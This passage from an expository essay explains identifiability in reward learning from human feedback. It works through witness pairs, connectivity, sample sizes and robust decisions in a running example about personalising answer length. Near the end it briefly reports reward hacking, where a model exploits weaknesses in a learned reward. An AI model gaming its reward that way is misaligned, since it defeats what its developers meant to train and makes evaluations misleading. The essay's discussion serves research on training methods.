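If answers depend on the rater's information and mood, and on how the question is worded, developers might aim for what people would want on reflection. The traveller from the earlier sections, for instance, might choose differently after learning about emissions and thinking it over.

A developer could observe some of this by giving some travellers information about emissions, giving others a week to think, asking a third group to discuss the choice, and recording what everyone books. With random assignment, the developer can identify how often people choose the plane under each condition, but learns less about individuals. Suppose 60% choose the plane without the information and 40% with it. The information may have moved 20% of travellers from plane to train and nobody the other way, or it may have moved all 60% from plane to train and the other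 40% from train to plane. Asking the same people before and after they see the information would distinguish these cases, provided that the first answer doesn't influence the second.

Nobody can observe complete reflection, because there is always another fact to consider. If people's answers stop changing as they learn more, the developer can assume, but not confirm, that the answers would stay the same. Where people settle may also depend on the order in which they consider things. A traveller who reads about emissions and then talks to family may settle on the train, but might have settled on the plane if the conversation had come first.

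No amount of data can settle which conditions ought to count. Suppose a traveller always picks the plane after reading the facts alone and always picks the train after discussing them with friends. One developer thinks discussion corrects oversights, and another thinks it adds social pressure. They could agree about what the traveller would choose under every condition and still disagree about what the assistant should book. More data might show that the traveller had misunderstood a fact, or tends to copy whichever friend speaks first. But a developer who discounts an answer for either reason is making a judgment about what good reflection is. Asking the traveller which answer to respect leads to the regress Bernheim and Rangel found in choices about choices.

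This disagreement doesn't always matter. If the traveller picks the train under every condition that anyone involved considers reasonable, the assistant can book it.

### Are preferences the right target?

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticize what they call the preferentist approach. On this view, people act roughly to satisfy their preferences, a utility function can represent those preferences, and rational agents maximize expected utility. An AI system should therefore satisfy the preferences of the person it serves, or their combined preferences if it serves many people.

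There is a good case for this approach. It has been very productive in economics, and it gives developers a definite target that they can test against choices. It also lets people judge what is good for them, whereas a developer who overrides their preferences must rely on someone else's judgment. A defender can accept that many ratings are poor evidence of preferences and ask for better ratings. A defender can also count the values people would hold on reflection as preferences formed under better conditions.

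Tan and colleagues object that people construct preferences from reasons and values, which may have no common scale. A traveller may care about the climate and about visiting elderly parents without having any rate of exchange between the two. If a form forces a choice, the reward model will treat the traveller's answer as if it reflected such a rate. Preferences also change over time and between contexts, so an instruction to satisfy them leaves unclear which ones to satisfy. Expected utility theory doesn't rule out unacceptable preferences, since a cruel person's preferences can be perfectly consistent.

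They propose that AI systems should instead follow standards that suit their role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate these standards. They would keep reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values, which may include comparing two translations of a manual.

Under this proposal, a good assistant would not have to predict what the undecided traveller would want after reflection. It could mention the emissions, ask how much the visit matters and leave the decision to the traveller. But the developer would still need evidence about which standards people accept. People's answers could depend on what they know, how the question is worded and who takes part in the negotiation, so they would need to be tested in the same ways.

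## Choosing what to collect next

A developer with money for one more round of feedback can decide what to buy in six steps:

1. Write down the decision and the feedback channel.
2. Search for a witness pair among the hypotheses that fit the present data.
3. If there is no such pair, buy more of the same data, because only sampling error remains.
4. If there is one, list observations on which the two hypotheses differ and take the cheapest.
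5. If no such observation is available, add an assumption and state it, narrow the target, or choose an action that does tolerably well under every remaining hypothesis.
6. Pilot the new data, and check any prediction that the assumptions make.

Then go back to step 2, because new data can eliminate one witness pair and leave another, as the third fruit budget did.

### An even split on answer length

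Suppose a team runs an assistant that explains household bills. The team has to decide whether to keep one answer length for everyone or build a feature that learns each user's preferred length. Each of 2,000 raters saw a short and a long answer to a typical question and had to pick one. The votes were anonymous, and 1,000 went to each length.

The team adopts the decision rule of Saravanan and colleagues, with both thresholds at 0.3. It will personalise if the stable disagreement τ is above 0.3 and the average chance α of having no preference is not. When the votes are even, a τ of 0.3 means that a feature that captured every rater's tendencies would match between 65% and 77% of their votes, while using the same length for everyone would match 50%. If α is above 0.3, the comparison itself needs to be improved, perhaps because raters don't know what the answer is for.

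### Searching for a witness pair

The quickest search is by hand. Take the hypothesis the team believes, change it in a way that the data cannot register, and see whether the decision changes too. Some changes to try:

| Data | Change |
|---|---|
| Comparisons by one rater | Widen some gaps in score and make the rater less careful about those pairs |
| Demonstrations | Move reward between an action and the state it leads to, or change the reward for outcomes that never occurred |
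| Choices under uncertainty | Raise the probability the person assigns to an outcome and lower its importance |
| Pooled votes | Replace undecided raters with two opposed groups |
| Ratings | Move the cut-offs between scores |
| Judgments of partial records | Lower the value of a success and raise the value of a hidden failure |

The change for pooled votes produces a witness pair here, because a single length suits undecided raters but opposed groups need personalisation. Under a third hypothesis, that nobody has a preference, the comparison needs rewriting.

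A computer can sometimes search for a witness pair. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat each piece of feedback as a constraint and keep every reward function that satisfies all of them. In their illustration, Alice drives along a road scattered with balls, squares and triangles, which she values at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The learner doesn't know these values and must use six pieces of her feedback to estimate how much more she likes always steering right than always steering left. The true difference is 0.39, but among the rewards that fit the feedback it ranges from −0.62 to 1.02. The rewards at the two ends of this range imply opposite preferences, so they are a witness pair for anyone choosing between steering left and steering right.

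That search is efficient because the problem has a mathematical form that neural-network reward models usually lack. A rougher method is to train several reward models from different random starting points and compare their decisions. If two models fit the data equally well but disagree, the team has a candidate pair. If they all agree, they may share the same inductive bias. Only a theorem or an exhaustive search can show that no witness pair exists, and even then the result depends on the assumed choice model.

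### Finding data that separate the pair

The team should write down what each hypothesis predicts for each observation it could collect. All three hypotheses predict that another 20,000 anonymous votes will split evenly, so those votes would not help distinguish them. Repeated questions would identify the opposed groups, and an abstain button would identify the raters with no preference, so the team needs both.

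Each change separates some pair of hypotheses that the other does not, so the two are complementary in the sense of Skalse and colleagues' theorem on combining sources. The theorem holds because the combination separates every pair that either source separates. If one source already separates every pair that the other does, adding the other can improve precision but cannot reduce the ambiguity.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the combination will be enough to make a particular decision. If the team had to choose a single length, it would still need to find out which raters care more, for example by asking how much they value getting the right length.

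Combining sources also assumes that they reflect the same values. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) works out when a robot should use demonstrations and when it should use comparisons. The paper proves that a robot learns most by taking the demonstrations first, since it can then aim its questions at whatever is still uncertain. The robot should stop asking when the next answer is expected to be worth less than the effort of getting it. In simulations and in user studies with a robot arm, the combined method learned rewards more efficiently than the alternatives. But the paper cites a 2017 study suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. A learner that fitted one reward to both kinds of data would learn a compromise between the two, and more data of both kinds would only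 make that compromise more precise. It is worth checking that two sources agree where they overlap before pooling them.

### Better questions in the same channel

Choosing a channel differs from active learning and optimal design, which usually look for the best questions within one channel. The RLHF survey by Liu and colleagues gives the standard formula. Suppose an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features, and write Δφ for the difference in features between two answers and p for the chance that the first wins. One comparison then adds

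p(1 − p) Δφ Δφᵀ

to the information about the weights. The best comparisons have very different features and an uncertain result. At p = 50% the factor p(1 − p) is 0.25, and at 95% it is 0.05, so for the same difference in features the close comparison is worth about five of the lopsided one. A D-optimal design picks the set of comparisons that maximizes the determinant of the total information, which makes the joint uncertainty about the weights as small as possible. Other methods also choose which rater to ask.

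These methods can save many labels, but they would not help with answer length. The formula assumes that everyone shares one reward, and p(1 − p) is highest for an even split. An algorithm that used it would keep selecting the length comparison until it had established precisely that the two answers were equally good, and then move on. It would do the same under all three hypotheses. Optimal design does detect one kind of identification failure, because the information matrix is singular when no available comparison varies a feature whose weight is being estimated. But τ is not one of the weights, so the matrix would not show that it is missing. Liu and colleagues accordingly treat the choice of target (an average, a subgroup's utility or a personal one) as something to settle before fitting a richer model.

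A question can also be informative in theory but too hard for a person to answer. Bıyık and colleagues imagine that a car has narrowed its passenger's preferred merging speed to between 20 and 30 mph. Asking whether the passenger prefers 24.9 or 25.1 mph would cut the range in half, but nobody can answer that. Their method therefore looks for informative questions that the person is also likely to find easy.

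### Acting without the missing data

If the company's privacy rules forbid linking votes to people, the team can't ask anyone twice. It could assume that tastes in length are stable, as long as it states the assumption next to any conclusion that depends on it. It could also narrow the target to which length gets more votes. The present data show that neither does, to within about two percentage points.

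The remaining option is an action that does tolerably well whichever hypothesis is true. Lazzati and Metelli make this precise. Let L(r, x) be the loss from choosing x when the true reward is r, and let F be the set of rewards that fit the data. The robust choice is the x that minimizes

max over r in F of L(r, x)

When the task is to estimate one number, the robust estimate is the midpoint of its range. For Alice the midpoint is 0.20, and the error can't exceed 0.82. Most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from F and treat it as the true one, so the error could reach 1.64. The robust estimate halves the maximum error, but 0.82 is still too large for a difference that may be 0.39. In such a case, Lazzati and Metelli advise collecting more feedback. If no more is available, they say, the developer has to accept a weaker guarantee.

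Their measure also improves on the yes-or-no test of Skalse and colleagues, because a witness pair may disagree about something that hardly matters. The table gives invented figures for how much worse each action would be for the team than the best action in the same column. The new option is a button that lets users switch between short and long answers.

| Action | Strong stable disagreement (τ = 0.5) | Little stable disagreement (τ = 0.1) | Worst case |
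|---|---|---|---|
| One length for everyone | $30,000 | $0 | $30,000 |
| Automatic personalisation | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Length button | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

The button is the robust choice, although it isn't the best action in either column. Lazzati and Metelli similarly found that when the task is to output a reward function, the robust one may not fit the data at all. The worst-case rule suits a team with no idea which hypothesis is more likely, but a team with good evidence that tastes rarely vary should weigh the columns by their probabilities.

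The table also shows that research into τ is worth at most $5,000 to the team. In each column, the button costs $5,000 more than the best action, and perfect knowledge of τ would let the team choose the best action instead.

### Identified but too expensive

Estimating an identifiable quantity can still take more data than is practical to collect. Pukdee and colleagues show that two properties determine how many comparisons it takes to train a reward model.

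The number of votes needed to tell which of two answers is better depends partly on the margin, the gap in score between them. For a majority vote to have at most a 5% chance of picking the worse answer, a developer needs about 10 votes if the better answer wins 73% of the time, 270 if it wins 55% and 6,800 if it wins 51%. When the margin is large, a few votes can show which answer is better, but estimating the size of the margin takes many more.

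The other is connectivity, which measures how well the comparisons in the data cover the differences that will matter in use. For two candidate score functions f and g, write Δf and Δg for the gaps they assign to a pair of answers. Connectivity is the smallest possible value of

(average of (Δf − Δg)² over the comparisons in the data) / (variance of f − g over the answers in use)

If it is zero, two functions can agree on every comparison in the data and still disagree about the answers in use, so the scores are not identifiable. If it is slightly above zero, the scores are identifiable in theory, but telling the functions apart takes an enormous sample. In practice, those functions can also be a witness pair, so the search should include them.

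If raters judging four answers, A to D, compare only A with B and C with D, connectivity is zero because nothing links the two pairs. If they also compare B with C, the four answers form a chain. Spreading the same number of comparisons evenly over all six pairs makes connectivity 3.4 times as high as in the chain. In the error bound of Pukdee and colleagues, halving the connectivity typically requires four times as many comparisons for the same guarantee.

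In their simulations, raising connectivity improved accuracy when the margins were large. When the margins were too small, it made no difference. They also trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four real data sets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a broad collection of instruction-following tasks:

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
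| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP beat the first two data sets, which concentrate on safety, despite its smaller margins. Connectivity is a plausible reason, but the comparison covers only four data sets, and PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity. The test labels came from another reward model, so accuracy here means agreement with that model. Pukdee and colleagues say that turning connectivity into a practical method for collecting data is still an open problem.

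### How many answers to buy

Saravanan and colleagues give sample sizes that guarantee the right action for every question, with probability at least 1 − δ. For Q questions whose τ and α are all at least Γ away from the thresholds, each question needs

(c / Γ²) × ln(6Q / δ)

answers of each kind, where c is 128 for anonymous votes, 32 for repeat pairs and 2 for votes with an abstain option. With one question, Γ = 0.2 and δ = 5%, that comes to about 15,320 anonymous votes, 3,830 repeat pairs and 240 votes with an abstain option.

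These are safe upper figures, and their simulations used far fewer answers. The prices below are invented. An ordinary vote costs $0.50, and bringing a rater back for a second vote costs another $1.

| | Safe bound | Largest simulated budget | The team's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous votes | 15,320 | 512 | None (2,000 in hand) |
| Repeat pairs | 3,830 | 64 | 200 |
| Votes with an abstain option | 240 | 64 | 260 |
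| Cost | $13,525 | $384 | $330 |

Neither of the first two columns is the right budget. The bound's budget is too large because it has to cover any population, including one with lopsided votes, where a small error in the average lean carries over into the estimate of τ. With an even split that error almost vanishes, so the team's 2,000 votes are plenty. In principle the team needs no separate anonymous votes at all, since repeat pairs also reveal the average lean. The simulated budgets are large enough for averaging over 360 questions but too small for a decision that rests on one. Their smallest margin was 0.13, and by a normal approximation 64 repeat pairs would put the estimate of τ on the wrong side of the threshold for about one question in seven when the true value was 0.02.

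The team can choose its sample size by comparing the cost of raters with the expected cost of misjudging τ. With 100 repeat pairs, the chance of misjudging τ is about 2% at most, which adds an expected cost of up to $440. With 200 pairs, that expected cost drops below $50 and the extra raters cost $165, so 200 pairs is the better choice. If the only option had been the safe bound, at $13,525, the team should have skipped the research and added the button.

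The team should also buy the data in two rounds. In the first, 260 raters answer with an abstain button, for $130. If more than 30% abstain, the comparison already needs reworking under the rule, so the team can skip the second round. Otherwise, it invites the raters back a month later, still with the button, and expects about 200 to return, for another $200.

Suppose 10% abstain in the first round. Of the 200 who return, 140 pick the same length as before, 24 switch and 36 abstain at least once. When votes are evenly split, τ is the share who repeat their choice minus the share who switch, or (140 − 24)/200 = 0.58. That is well above 0.3, so the team should personalise. If the estimate had been between 0.2 and 0.4, it would have been too close to 0.3 to decide, and the button would have been the sensible choice.

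A team with 1,000 questions would do better to test a random sample of them than to repeat this for each one. Repeating it would raise the bound per question by a factor of only 2.4, but the total by a factor of about 2,400.

### Piloting and testing the assumptions

Before paying for the full dataset, the team can try the form on 20 raters and ask them what they thought the abstain button meant. Once the team has all the data, it can also run some stricter checks.

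Both kinds of vote reveal the average lean, so they have to agree. Suppose that 40% of raters had chosen the short answer, 20% the long one, and 40% had abstained. If raters without a preference split evenly when the form forces them to choose, the short answer should have won 60% of the original votes, but it won 50%. Raters without a preference would then have picked the long answer three times out of four, and the form would have produced the even split in the original votes. A sample of 260 is large enough to detect a discrepancy of this size.

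Raters might also answer consistently because they remember their first answer, or because of something particular to that question. For another $0.50 each, the returning raters can compare a short and a long answer to a new question, where they have no earlier answer to remember. This tests whether a person's taste carries over from one question to the next, which it must for a personalised length to be useful. The team should also compare the first-round answers of the raters who came back with those of the 60 or so who didn't.

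Passing these checks doesn't prove the assumptions. Raters who always click the longer answer because it looks thorough would pass all of them.

### Three ways to go wrong

The most common mistake is to treat a good fit as proof that the data identify the right hypothesis. A reward model that predicts 50% for the length question is perfectly calibrated under all three hypotheses. Reports that make this mistake usually defend their conclusion by citing accuracy on held-out votes. Those votes come from the same channel as the training votes, so they can't distinguish between hypotheses that the training votes don't. A team that suspects this mistake can look for a second model that fits equally well but leads to a different recommendation.

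Default settings can also introduce assumptions that the user never chose. Software may discard ties, replace each set of votes with its majority, fix β at 1 or set a discount factor of 0.99. Changing a default reveals such an assumption if the decision changes but the fit hardly does. For example, setting the firm's scrap value to zero changed the predicted entry subsidy but hardly affected the fit.

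The third mistake is to collect data that can't change the decision. It is easy to make because more votes narrow the confidence interval, which looks like progress. Before each purchase, somebody should name a result that would change what the team does. Nobody could name one for another 20,000 anonymous votes on answer length, or for a second round after most raters had abstained in the first.

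### If feedback training already works

A serious objection, and one that is right for many uses, is that developers don't need identifiability analysis to choose what data to collect. They trained useful assistants on human comparisons for years, mostly without it. Liu and colleagues credit RLHF with a central role in landmark models such as InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022.

Identifiability arguments explain part of the success. Choosing among answers to the same prompt is an easy target, and the constants that comparisons leave undetermined don't affect the choice. Developers also usually penalize the model for moving far from its starting point, which keeps its answers closer to the kind raters have judged. And developers change the channel more than the objection implies. For example, they rewrite instructions, and for some tasks they replace raters with automatic checks of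 whether an answer is correct.

The evidence that training succeeded often comes from the same kind of data as the training itself. Liu and colleagues note that both reward learning and arena-style model rankings rely on pairwise comparisons. If raters overlook a hidden error during training, similar raters will probably overlook it during evaluation, and the model will seem to have improved. The survey also describes reward hacking, in which a model exploits weaknesses in the learned reward, as a limitation of standard training. Some of those weaknesses are estimation errors that more comparisons would fix, while others arise where the comparisons never determined the reward.

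Trial and error is a reasonable substitute when mistakes are easy to notice and correct. If the team guesses wrong about answer length, users will complain and the team can change the setting. It works less well when a mistake does harm before anyone notices, or when the data cost more than paying someone to think the problem through for an afternoon. There is still little direct evidence for the procedure. Saravanan and colleagues tested their rule on simulated raters, and Lazzati and Metelli tested theirs on a toy road. Neither experiment shows that developers who work this way build better systems.
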